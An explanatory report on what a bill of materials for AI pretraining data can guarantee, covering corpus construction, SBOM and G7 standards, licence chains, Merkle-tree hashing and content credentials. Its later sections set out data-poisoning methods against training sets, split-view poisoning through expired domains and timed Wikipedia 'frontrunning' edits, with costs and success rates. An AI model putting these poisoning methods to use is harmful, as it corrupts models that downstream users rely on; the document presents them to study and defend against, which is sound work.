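# What a bill of materials for pretraining data could and could not guarantee

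## What a data bill of materials is, and five things it might guarantee

A data bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the datasets used to train an AI model. For each dataset, it gives the name, version, source, licence and processing steps, usually with cryptographic marks that let a reader check the files. The idea comes from software, where companies exchange lists of the components in their programs. For a large language model, the list would mainly cover the pretraining corpus, which is the large body of text, mostly from the web, that developers first train the model on. A hospital buying a model may want the list to check whether anyone tampered with the data, while a novelist may want to know whether her books are in it. Whether one list can serve both depends on what it guarantees, which in turn depends on how the corpus is built.

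### How developers make a pretraining corpus

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail because the Allen Institute for AI has made the model's weights, training code and training data public. The institute extracted the text from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave 252.6 billion documents. It then used simple rules to remove pages that came from spam or adult sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, or were not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. About two thirds of these were exact copies of other documents, and many of the rest were near-copies that differed only in a header or footer. After removing both kinds of copies and cutting repeated passages from the remaining documents, the institute had 9.7 billion documents.

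The team then had to decide in what proportions to mix web pages, academic PDFs, code from GitHub, mathematical text and Wikipedia. It trained many tiny models on different mixes, measured each model on a set of benchmarks, and used the results to predict the best mix. Classifiers also sorted the web text into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality, so that the best pages could appear up to seven times in the final mix and the worst not at all. The final mix had 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) from 3.87 billion documents, and 76% of the tokens came from the web.

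Many developers also add synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on a mid-sized language model, lists it as one of four main sources, along with web crawls, code and PDFs. Synthetic text is awkward for a bill of materials because its immediate source is a model with its own training corpus.

Small choices in this process have large effects. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a corpus at the Chinese company Meituan from 184.9 billion raw Common Crawl documents. They loosened the usual filtering thresholds after finding that the rules removed good pages on mathematics and science because formulas contain too few letters. With their settings, 34.2 billion documents passed the rules, compared with the 12.7 billion that would have passed under conventional settings. Two developers could therefore both truthfully record their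 data as "Common Crawl, filtered" even if their corpora differed by more than 20 billion documents.

Developers make some choices before any of this, including how to crawl the web. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own web crawlers, and that outsiders do not know how those crawlers find pages or which ones they fetch first. Orr also argues that developers write their documentation afterwards and present a series of improvised decisions as a tidy sequence. *Olmo 3* reports a small example of such improvisation. The team first tuned its mix of topics on someone else's web corpus, because its own was not finished, and expected the preferences to carry over to its own.

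No person reads the resulting data. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label 500,000 documents, then trained a small model on those labels and used it to score the rest for qualities such as coherence and safety. At the Allen Institute, people looked at documents to work out which types are too private to train on, but models did the screening. One model checked the first page of each PDF, and a smaller one checked the first 5,000 characters.

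The running example in this report is a corpus of 260 billion tokens, in about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. That document length is realistic, since documents in the Allen Institute's full pool average about 930 tokens. The total is modest, less than a twentieth of the institute's final mix. A person who spent three minutes on each document and worked 2,000 hours a year would still need 6,500 years to finish.

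### From software components to datasets

Most programs contain a lot of code that their makers did not write. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists those components and how they depend on one another. The Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set the first official US baseline for SBOMs, two months after an executive order on cybersecurity called for one. It specified seven pieces of information: each component's supplier, name, version, other identifiers and place in the chain of dependencies, plus the list's author and the time it was written.

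People mainly use such a list to look things up. When researchers find a flaw in a common software library, a company with SBOMs can search them for the library instead of writing to every supplier. The same list helps the company track licences. A name and a version number are mostly enough for these purposes, and the 2021 baseline included neither a hash nor a signature, the two cryptographic marks that most hopes for a data bill of materials depend on.

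The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) with 17 partner agencies and released it on 29 July 2026. The revision adds a hash and a licence for each component, and a signature from the list's author. Authors are also asked to distinguish what they do not know from what they are withholding. But they may still leave out files that are not code, and a training corpus consists almost entirely of such files. Even the GitHub code in it is used as text to learn from and does not run as part of the product. CISA applies the baseline to AI software too, but leaves the extra fields that AI may need to other guidance.

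According to Friedman and Leiserson's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the extension to AI began with two CISA officials, who wrote in August 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data they depend on. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group took up the idea and set out the concept in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (June 2025). In May 2026 the group published a list of minimum elements, ten of them for datasets, including a hash, the provenance and the licence. The elements are voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson object that it is hard to treat them as a minimum when nobody has to supply them.

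*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that builds on the same idea. Sourcelume has a format in which a developer can publish a model's training datasets, and the paper compares it to an SBOM for models. According to the paper, Sourcelume puts claims into a common form at a stable address so that others can check them, but does not judge whether the claims are true.

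The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that a bill of materials for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure, and that users must connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and to security advisories. ANSSI, the French member of the group, is more hopeful in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), which states that the list "effectively ensures the cybersecurity of an AI system" once combined with the right tools. But it is hard to find the right tools for data. A vulnerability scanner looks up a component's name and version in a catalogue of known flaws, and most of the 260 million documents in the example corpus have no entry in such a catalogue.

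### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit of the file changes it. (Corpus builders already use hashes for another purpose, since two documents with the same hash are almost certainly exact copies.)

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular secret key approved an exact sequence of bytes. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

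An attestation is a signed statement about how something was made, such as that a certain filtering program took in file A and produced file B. The signature identifies who made the statement but doesn't show that it is true. CISA makes a similar distinction for SBOMs. A recipient can use the author's signature to confirm where the list came from and that nobody has altered it since, but accuracy, coverage and completeness require other checks, which CISA leaves out of its minimum elements.

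### Five guarantees

Suppose the developer of the example corpus publishes a signed record of 40 datasets, one of which is a copy of an online encyclopedia. A reader might want five things from the record: integrity, origin, completeness, use and fitness.

Integrity means that the data are unchanged. If a researcher downloads the encyclopedia file and its hash matches the one in the record, she knows that she has the same bytes as the developer. She does not know where those bytes came from. The hashes would also match if somebody had rewritten a hundred articles before the developer computed the recorded hash.

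Origin means that the data came from the named source. If the encyclopedia's publisher signs each release, the researcher can check the signature and rule out a forgery by anyone who lacks the publisher's key. But even if all 40 suppliers sign their data and every signature passes, the developer may still have used a forty-first dataset, such as a collection of pirated novels, and left it off the list without making any line of the record false.

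Completeness means that nothing is missing from the list. Much of the value of an ordinary SBOM depends on this, because people draw conclusions from what is not listed. CISA wants a recipient to be able to conclude that a newly reported flaw does not affect them if the SBOM does not list the flawed component. Similarly, a novelist who finds none of her books in a data bill of materials can conclude that they were not in the pretraining data only if the list is complete. In the Sourcelume format that Nierbeck and Goodyear describe, a developer can mark its disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. This label is more informative than no label, but a disclosure marked "complete" is still only the developer's claim.

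A guarantee of use means that the developer trained the model on exactly this list. A full and accurate inventory does not establish this, because a developer could honestly document one corpus and then release a model trained on another. The list and the training data can also differ without any bad faith. According to *Olmo 3*, the team trained the smaller of its two models on the whole mix of 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped the larger one at 5.5 trillion, leaving about 7% of the mix unused at that stage. The team also says that the mixes it released are reconstructions of what it sampled during training, so an exact match between record and model is a demanding standard even for a developer this open.

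Omissions are easier to find in software. CISA suggests that organisations use binary analysis, the inspection of a finished program, to find components that an SBOM leaves out. This can work because a component stays identifiable inside the program that contains it. Training instead mixes the effects of many documents in the same weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. It adjusts the weights in a long series of small steps, and each step for the larger *Olmo 3* model drew on about 8 million tokens, or several thousand documents. A model can recite some passages, especially ones that appeared many times in its training data, but an inspector cannot recover a full list of the training documents from the weights.

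Fitness means that the data contain nothing harmful or unlawful. Data can meet the other four guarantees and still be unfit. For example, a scanned bank statement may be unaltered and may really come from a particular public archive of PDFs, the archive may be on a complete list, and the model may have trained on exactly that list. No model should learn from the bank statement, but a filter that checks only the first page for private information will miss account details that start on the second. An attacker may also write a web page to change how models behave, a technique known as data poisoning, and an accurate record would list the page's site along with all the others. Fitness does not guarantee the other four properties either, because a developer can train on harmless, properly licensed text and keep no record of it.

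## What the record contains, and how much of it gets filled in

Each of the 40 datasets in the example record needs its own entry, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's list shows what an entry might contain. Suppose the largest dataset is a filtered web crawl, with 200 million of the corpus's 260 million documents.

### The ten elements, applied to a web crawl

Four of the ten elements identify the dataset: name, description, content and identifier. The creator can choose any name. The description gives the main use, such as pretraining or evaluation, and can mention whether the dataset is public. Content means subject matter and file format. The working group's examples of subject matter, financial data and medical records, suit a hospital archive better than a web crawl, which covers many subjects. The identifier is a web address or similar string unique to the dataset.

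The next element is a hash of "the dataset file". A large crawl usually consists of many files, so the developer has to decide what to hash. Readers also need to know which algorithm produced the hash, but the working group lists the algorithm as a separate element only for models.

Provenance would take the most effort to fill in. It covers the sources, the collection method, the creator, and every cleaning, curation and labelling step. For a crawl, this could be one sentence or a long technical report, but one sentence would not distinguish two crawls with different filtering thresholds.

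For statistical properties, the working group suggests figures such as the mean, median and skewness, which make sense for a table of blood pressures. For a web crawl, the developer could give the number of documents and their average length or, more usefully, the share of text from each of the largest sites.

Sensitivity covers personal data, copyrighted material, medical or financial records, and data related to national security. A crawl of 200 million pages will almost certainly contain personal data and copyrighted text, and probably some medical details. Since this is true of nearly every large crawl, a truthful answer does little to distinguish one crawl from another.

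The dependency relationship is ambiguous. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *G7 SBOM for AI* (2026) defines it as a list of the software the developer used to create and maintain the dataset, and any other dataset from which that dataset is largely derived. But a third-party, machine-readable version defines it as the link between a model and the datasets behind it. One developer might therefore list its filtering tools here and another its model.

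The last element, the licence, is a link to a licensing document. A crawl has no single licence. Its compiler can put terms on the collection, but the rights in each page belong to whoever wrote it, unless that person has given them away.

The ten elements include neither a version nor a date, although the working group requests both for models. A date matters a lot for a crawl because the same address may hold different text a month later. A careful developer could put the date under provenance.

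Here is what the entry for the example crawl might look like, with invented values.

| Element | Sample value | What a machine can check | What rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Example Web, English | The field is not empty | That the name fits the data |
| Description | Main pretraining source; not public | The field is not empty | The use |
| Content | General web text in JSON files | The file format and, roughly, the language | Little, if the files are available |
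| Identifier | A web address | The address works | That it leads to the data used in training |
| Hash | A string of 64 characters | The files match it | That these are the files used in training |
| Provenance | 12 Common Crawl snapshots; filtered by language, length and quality; duplicates removed | The snapshots exist | Nearly everything else, unless the code is public |
| Statistical properties | 200 million documents; mean length 1,000 tokens | Both figures | Nothing, if the files are available |
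| Sensitivity | May contain personal data and copyrighted text | Some examples of each | That there is nothing worse |
| Dependency relationship | Derived from Common Crawl; filtered with an in-house classifier | The named source exists | That the list of tools and sources is right |
| Licence | A link to the terms of the collection | The link works | That the terms cover the pages |

Most of the machine checks require the files. If the developer keeps the crawl private, as in this example, an outsider's program can confirm that the fields are filled in and the public links work, but it cannot recompute the hash or count the documents.

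### Datasheets, SPDX and CycloneDX

The idea of standard dataset documentation predates the G7 list. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru and colleagues, introduced the datasheet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a protocol for disclosing a dataset's composition, collection process, intended uses and licensing. Dataset creators answer in prose, so they can explain things that a fixed form would leave out, such as why a filter removed most pages in a certain dialect. However, a company with 500 models can't easily search 500 prose documents for one dataset.

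SPDX, an SBOM format developed under the Linux Foundation, puts much of the same information into fields. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group extended the format to AI. The group drew on datasheets, among other sources, and considered 103 candidate fields for models and datasets. The version it released in April 2024 has 18 fields for datasets, covering matters such as origin, size, preprocessing, known biases and anonymisation, but only six are required. To encourage adoption, the group required the information that real projects were most likely to have already and left more ambitious fields for later. A developer can therefore meet the requirements without finding out anything new about its data. Some of the fields, including the one for the collection process, still take free text, as datasheets do.

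CycloneDX is the other main format. The *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published by the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, explains how to use it for machine learning. A developer can describe a dataset briefly inside the model's entry or give it a full entry of its own. The guide illustrates the brief method with a fictional health company that trains a model on private patient data. The description consists of the dataset's type, its name ("ACME Midwest health data"), the classification "private" and a web address that outsiders probably can't open. A reader learns that the dataset exists and roughly what it is about.

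OWASP prefers full entries for most security and compliance purposes because they can hold provenance, a history of changes and attestations. In its example, each dataset's identifier points to an exact version on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. This is much better than a name alone. The two datasets have different identifiers, but the example mistakenly names both "UltraFeed-back dataset", which is right for only one of them. A format check wouldn't catch this, since a name can be any text.

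### How fine the list should be

The G7 elements don't limit how much data one entry may cover. A developer can write "web crawl" under provenance and satisfy the format, even if the entry covers 200 million documents from a huge number of sites.

A reader needs smaller units to find anything. Suppose a security firm reports that attackers controlled a certain website for a week in March. The hospital from the introduction can act on this if the record lists the crawled domains with dates, but not if it lists only "web crawl". The novelist needs a list of documents, because the list of domains may omit her publisher's site but include a file-sharing site she has never heard of that hosts a pirated copy of her novel. Even a list of documents would help her only if she could search it by title or content, because web addresses often contain neither and hashes never contain either.

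A list of the documents in the example crawl would take up 30 gigabytes, at 150 bytes for each address and hash. The text itself would take up about 800 gigabytes, at four bytes a token. The developer could keep the list in a separate file and refer to it from the entry. Size is therefore a weak excuse for stopping at one line, although a developer may have other reasons not to publish a list of everything it collected.

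### Ingredients that have ingredients

Even a list of every document leaves out what went into those documents. If one of the 40 datasets is synthetic text, the model that wrote it is also an ingredient. The G7 provenance element covers the methods used to create synthetic data, but not the generating model's corpus. An entry could refer to that model's own bill of materials, which could refer to others, but the chain would end at a model whose developer has published nothing.

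In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) used published reports to trace by hand the chains of dependencies behind 15 families of models. They recorded 1,161 datasets, models, websites and other items, some of them nine steps away from the model at the end of the chain. The real chains are longer, because the researchers stopped at any website, commercial AI service, unnamed source or other large model. Their map for *Olmo 3* has 681 items, including 270 datasets, 163 models and 166 benchmarks, which mostly serve to test models. Their map for GPT-4 has only 38 items because OpenAI disclosed so little. In 14 of the 15 maps, some dependencies lead back to an unnamed source, including for models that their developers describe as fully open.

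These gaps can undermine a developer's own rules. *Olmo 3* avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of their licence. But Hong and colleagues found that it was fine-tuned on prompts from a dataset that included prompts from a second dataset, and Llama 3.1 had rewritten the prompts in the second. A record that listed only the datasets used directly would not have shown this.

A web crawl can also contain synthetic text that nobody meant to include. According to Hong and colleagues, Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude 4 was repeating false statements that Claude 3 had made up, and worked out that it had accidentally collected Claude 3's output from the web. Even an honest bill of materials written before this discovery could not have listed Claude 3 as an ingredient.

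Models can also shape a corpus without writing any of it. GPT-4o, for example, supplied the labels behind Li and colleagues' quality scores. Hong and colleagues count this kind of filtering as a dependency. A developer could name the filter under the G7 dependency element, but might not name the model that supplied the filter's training labels.

Fine-tuned models raise the same problem. OWASP's example of full entries describes a medical model built on Llama 3 and lists two public datasets used to tune it. The list omits the far larger corpus on which Meta pretrained Llama 3. A reader could easily think the filled-in datasets field covers the pretraining data.

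### Nearly 98,000 generated records

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, measured how much information a program can collect about popular models. They started with 2.9 million public models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then ran a free OWASP tool that compiles what it finds in a model's repository, such as licence tags and the model card (a page of documentation), into a CycloneDX record. The tool generated these records, not the models' developers, so the study measures what the developers had made available in a form the tool could read.

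The tool also scores each record out of 100 by checking which fields are present in five categories:

score = P × (20r + 20m + 20c + 30d + 10e)

Here *r* is the share of required fields that are present, *m* the share for metadata, *c* for basic facts about the model, *d* for the model card and *e* for links to outside sources. *P* is a penalty that removes 10% of the score if two or three critical fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. It removes a further 5% if at least five important fields are missing.

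| Category | Maximum points | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.8% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.5% | 5.9 |
| Outside links | 10 | 68.0% | 6.8 |

The average points add up to 57, and penalties lower the mean score to 54.3. The scores are close together, all between 46.6 and 68.7.

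The four required fields are the name of the record format, the format's version, the record's serial number and the record's own version. All four describe the record, and the tool can supply them for any model. Erfan and colleagues also excluded files that failed a check of the basic structure, so a missing field would have been surprising. The perfect result for required fields therefore gives every model 20 points that have nothing to do with its documentation.

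A model whose developer has documented almost nothing still gets nearly half marks. Taking the lowest share the study found in each category gives 49.1 points, or 46.6 after a 5% penalty, which matches the lowest score in the study.

The score also does not depend on what the fields contain. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The datasets field was present for 38,542 models, or 39%. It is one of more than a dozen fields in the model-card category, so filling it in adds only about two points, and a developer who names one of 40 datasets gets the same points as one who names all 40. The 269 records with the top score of 68.7 came mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and included many repackaged copies. Meta, Google and Alibaba have not released the pretraining corpora of those three families.

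In other ways the scores are too low. Seven model-card fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 records. At least some developers had probably written about how to use their models, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in the tool may affect which fields appear. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) describe a clear case in which the tool found the technical paper for one of the Allen Institute's models but marked the energy use as missing, although the paper reports 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining.

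Xu and colleagues then measured how much such gaps matter for 26 models that write code. They rated each model's disclosure on 20 ethical topics, such as consent, licensing and working conditions, with a language model judging the evidence. The average was 1.77 out of 5 from model cards alone and 2.82 when they followed the links to papers and other documents. A low score can therefore mean that a developer put the information somewhere else. But following links also causes errors, because a paper may describe a different version of the model. For topics such as fair wages and working conditions, they found no evidence for more than half of the models, however many documents they read.

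### Licences along the chain

Developers fill in the licence more often than most fields, and 73% of the records that Erfan and colleagues generated had one. It is less clear whether the licence reflects the underlying data. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset on Hugging Face to a model trained on it and then to an application on GitHub. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. The researchers counted vague labels such as "other" as no licence, so the true figure may be somewhat lower.

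A dataset without a licence normally leaves all rights with its creator. Yet 88.8% of the chains that began with such a dataset led to a model with a definite licence. One popular model for comparing sentences, used by 1,656 applications, has a permissive Apache licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence. A few datasets account for most of the problem, so fixing their labels would help a great deal. The Pile and BookCorpus, two text collections used for pretraining, have no declared licence, and models trained on them reach 2,139 and 1,695 applications respectively.

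Licence restrictions are also often lost between dataset and application. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases, but share-alike licences, which require people to pass on the same terms, survived in only 4.7%. The Wikipedia dataset began 4,849 chains, of which only 86 kept both kinds of terms attached to it. The encyclopedia's entry in the example record could therefore list the right licence while the applications built on the model omit it. However, the study tracks labels and does not establish whether the law requires a model to inherit the licence of its training text.

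These chains come only from the 7.1% of models on Hugging Face that declare their training datasets in their metadata. The 39% in the study by Erfan and colleagues is probably higher because they kept only models with more than 100 downloads. Jewitt and colleagues could not study the models that declare nothing, so they don't know whether developers who disclose their data handle licences better or worse than those who don't.

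A dataset may have a licence label but not include the licence itself. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues audited 1,015 datasets with permissive labels and found that 96.5% lacked the full licence text, which the G7 licence element is supposed to link to. A program can detect missing text, but a false label is harder to detect. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the permissive MIT licence, though the authors and publishers had never agreed to it. A bill of materials that listed Books3 with that licence would have received full credit for the licence field.

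## What hashes and signatures prove about a corpus

If somebody hashed the original file, a reader can detect changes to it by checking the hash. Hashes and signatures can therefore support claims about a corpus's integrity and origin, even if nobody could read the corpus in full. However, a false licence label can pass every automatic check.

### From 260 million documents to 32 bytes

A single hash of the whole example corpus would reveal any later change, but a reader would need all 1,040 gigabytes of text to check one document. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes of individual documents in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until one hash is left.

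Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define the tree precisely. They wrote their specification for public logs of website certificates, but the method works for any list of files. If H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by", then:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ document)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

Putting the byte 0x00 in front of each document and 0x01 in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them prevents anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a document.

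Suppose a corpus has four documents, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each one, combines the hashes of A and B, combines those of C and D, and combines the two results into a final hash, called the root. To prove that C is in the corpus, the developer supplies the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. A reader who has C can hash it, combine the result with the other two hashes in order, and check whether she gets the published root. A forger would need a different document that leads to the same root. Nobody knows a practical way to find one when the hashes are made with SHA-256, a standard algorithm that produces 32-byte hashes.

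For the example corpus, the numbers are:

| Quantity | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---:|
| Text | 260 billion tokens × 4 bytes | 1,040 GB |
| Hashes of all documents | 260 million × 32 bytes | 8.3 GB |
| Levels from a document to the root | log₂(260 million) = 27.95, rounded up | 28 |
| Proof that one document is included | 28 hashes × 32 bytes | 896 bytes |
| Root | one hash | 32 bytes |

Doubling the corpus would add only one hash to each proof.

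Such a proof shows that a document is in the tree, but it is harder to show that a document is absent. If the developer published all 8.3 gigabytes of hashes, the novelist could hash her book and look for a match. But one extra space in the developer's copy would change the hash, so finding no match would be very weak evidence that her book is absent.

The developer then signs the root. One signature covers all 260 million documents because changing any of them would change the root. However, the developer could sign a different root next year and claim it was the original. To prevent this, the developer can enter the signed root in a public log when it finishes the corpus.

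In the system that Laurie and colleagues describe, the log is also a Merkle tree, which grows as people add entries. The log returns a signed timestamp for each submission, and anyone can request a short proof that today's log still begins with everything in last month's log. For a log with a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes. The operator could still cheat by showing different logs to different people, so the specification tells users to treat each log as a trusted third party.

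These logs work well for certificates because a website's owner knows which certificates she requested and can spot one that she didn't. Outsiders don't know what the root of a private corpus should be, so they can't catch a developer that logged a false record from the start. If a regulator and a customer both check the log, they can still catch a developer that gives them different records for the same model.

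Hashes can also protect the developer from tampering. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) sets out a scheme for labelled sound recordings in which each leaf of a hash tree covers a recording's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, so changing one label changes the root. The training program checks the root before loading any data and stops if it doesn't match. Joint guidance (2025) from the NSA, CISA and other security agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand similarly advises organisations to stop training and audit their database if its certificate fails a check.

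### Harmless changes that break the match

Because any change to a page changes its hash, many failed matches have innocent causes.

A researcher who crawls the same addresses a month later can collect the same articles and still fail the hash check. The pages will have new dates, adverts and comments. Even where a page looks the same, her software may keep a menu that the developer's software removed, or store an accented letter as different bytes.

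The effect of a changed filter is easier to trace if the developer has kept the hash of each document. If the developer loosens a length limit and lets in another million documents, the root changes but the hashes of the original 260 million documents do not. Comparing the old and new lists of hashes then shows exactly which documents are new. Someone who has only the two roots can tell only that something changed.

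The law may require a developer to delete a document, for example when a woman asks for a page about her to be removed. The developer can delete the text but keep its hash in the tree, so that readers can still check all the other documents against the old root. However, nobody can then verify what the missing page contained, and the hash may itself reveal personal information. If the page held only her name and telephone number, someone could hash her name with every possible number until one matched.

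*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for valuing training data, hashes the data together with a secret random number. This standard remedy prevents guessing, but it would also prevent the novelist from looking for the hash of her own book. NSA, CISA and partners face a similar conflict. They recommend a database that only allows additions, but acknowledge that organisations may need to delete old material.

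### Datasets that are only lists of addresses

The best evidence that hashing helps comes from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). Many image datasets contain web addresses and captions but no images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images from the original sites, sometimes years after the dataset's maintainers collected the addresses. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, an attacker can buy the name and put different images at the same addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the user see different images at the same address.

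Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets in 2022. The share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in a dataset released that year to 6.48% in one from 2010. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have taken control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset for less than $60 a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so some of its domains had expired before it was released. Even on the day of its release, $1,000 would have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images.

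The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether people still downloaded these datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, although their servers returned only error messages. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none. The one suspicious domain belonged to a speculator serving adverts.

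They then tested whether such small amounts of poison could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image model on the result. The model gave the attacker's label to six of the ten target images. In a parallel test, an image generator's safety filter wrongly flagged nine of ten harmless images as unsafe. This was a single training run with few targets, but it shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the captions or much of the data.

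In the proposed defence against split-view poisoning, the maintainer publishes a hash of each image, and the user's download program discards any image that doesn't match. This protects any image that the maintainer hashed before the attack, but it also discards a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites had probably resized or re-encoded many of the online images that no longer matched. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small visual changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a harmful image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

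After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to a download tool that accounted for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But the check is optional, and LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no such hashes. Publishing hashes also doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

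The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Both points seem right to me, in that the defence was old and people were not using it.

A text corpus built from Common Crawl is less exposed to pages changing after they are collected, because Common Crawl distributes the text itself. The risk returns if the developer of the example corpus publishes only a list of addresses, perhaps for copyright reasons. Anyone rebuilding the corpus from that list then needs a hash for each address to tell whether the page has changed.

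### Bad text that is already in the snapshot

Wikipedia has a different weakness, which hashing does not fix. Anyone can edit an article, and volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the whole site. If a malicious edit is live when the snapshot program copies the article, it stays in that snapshot even after an editor removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning.

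The attacker has to know when the program will reach a given article. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia started a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and several programs worked through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. The copying time could therefore be estimated from the previous snapshot:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time of the article's last copy − start of the last snapshot)

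If the program reached an article five hours after the start last time, it would probably take about five hours again. The researchers estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour of the copy, and about 32% of the reversions they studied took more than an hour. From the timing errors and the speed of reversions, they calculated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

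These are estimates, since the researchers made no edits. Limits on rapid editing and account bans would make it very hard to reach 6.5% of articles. But an attacker may need only a few articles, and can try again if an editor reverts the first edit.

Suppose a false passage is live for 40 minutes in the encyclopedia from the example record, and the snapshot program copies it during that time. The publisher then hashes and signs the finished file. When the developer downloads the file, both the hash and the signature pass. If someone later removes the passage from a copy of the snapshot, that copy fails both checks.

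Defences against frontrunning therefore involve timing. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit made at a random time. Alternatively, it could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before release. Editors reverted about 50% of the bad edits in the study within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both defences are weaker for articles that few people watch, and neither stops an edit that looks reasonable to editors but is meant to influence a model.

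Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to Wikipedia, and researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged it. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and partners still described the snapshots as taken at known times. Common Crawl is harder to protect because no trusted editor reviews changes to the web, and a page can legitimately change completely overnight.

Some proposals for signed records blur the difference between tampering and poisoning. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a signed bill of materials for AI and includes poisoning detection among its uses, because an altered dataset will fail its hash check. The check works if the attacker alters the data after the developer hashes it, but it would not detect the false passage in the encyclopedia. The paper does warn that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

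### Signatures from authors and publishers

If publishers signed their web pages, a developer could check where each page came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for this kind of signing, used mainly for photographs and video. Its signed records are called content credentials.

In a C2PA credential, the signer makes statements about a file, such as which program created or edited it, and includes a hash that ties the statements to the file (C2PA, 2025). A digital signature covers the whole record. Software that reads the credential checks the hash, the signature, and whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. A timestamp from a trusted service can keep the credential valid after the certificate expires.

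Even the integrity check has gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critical study of the standard, notes that a credential can exclude parts of a file from the hash, so readers cannot detect changes to those parts. An attacker may also remove a credential and attach a new one with different statements, according to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026).

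The C2PA standard only recently added support for embedding credentials in text. Its guidance for version 2.2 still gave text as an example of a format that can't hold a credential, so credentials had to be stored elsewhere. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three methods in version 2.4: invisible characters, a block in a comment or at the top of the file, and HTML tags. Ordinary corpus processing would destroy many of these credentials. Programs that extract text from a page discard its HTML tags, and cutting a repeated passage changes the text that the author signed. A developer would have to check the credentials before cleaning the pages and record the results.

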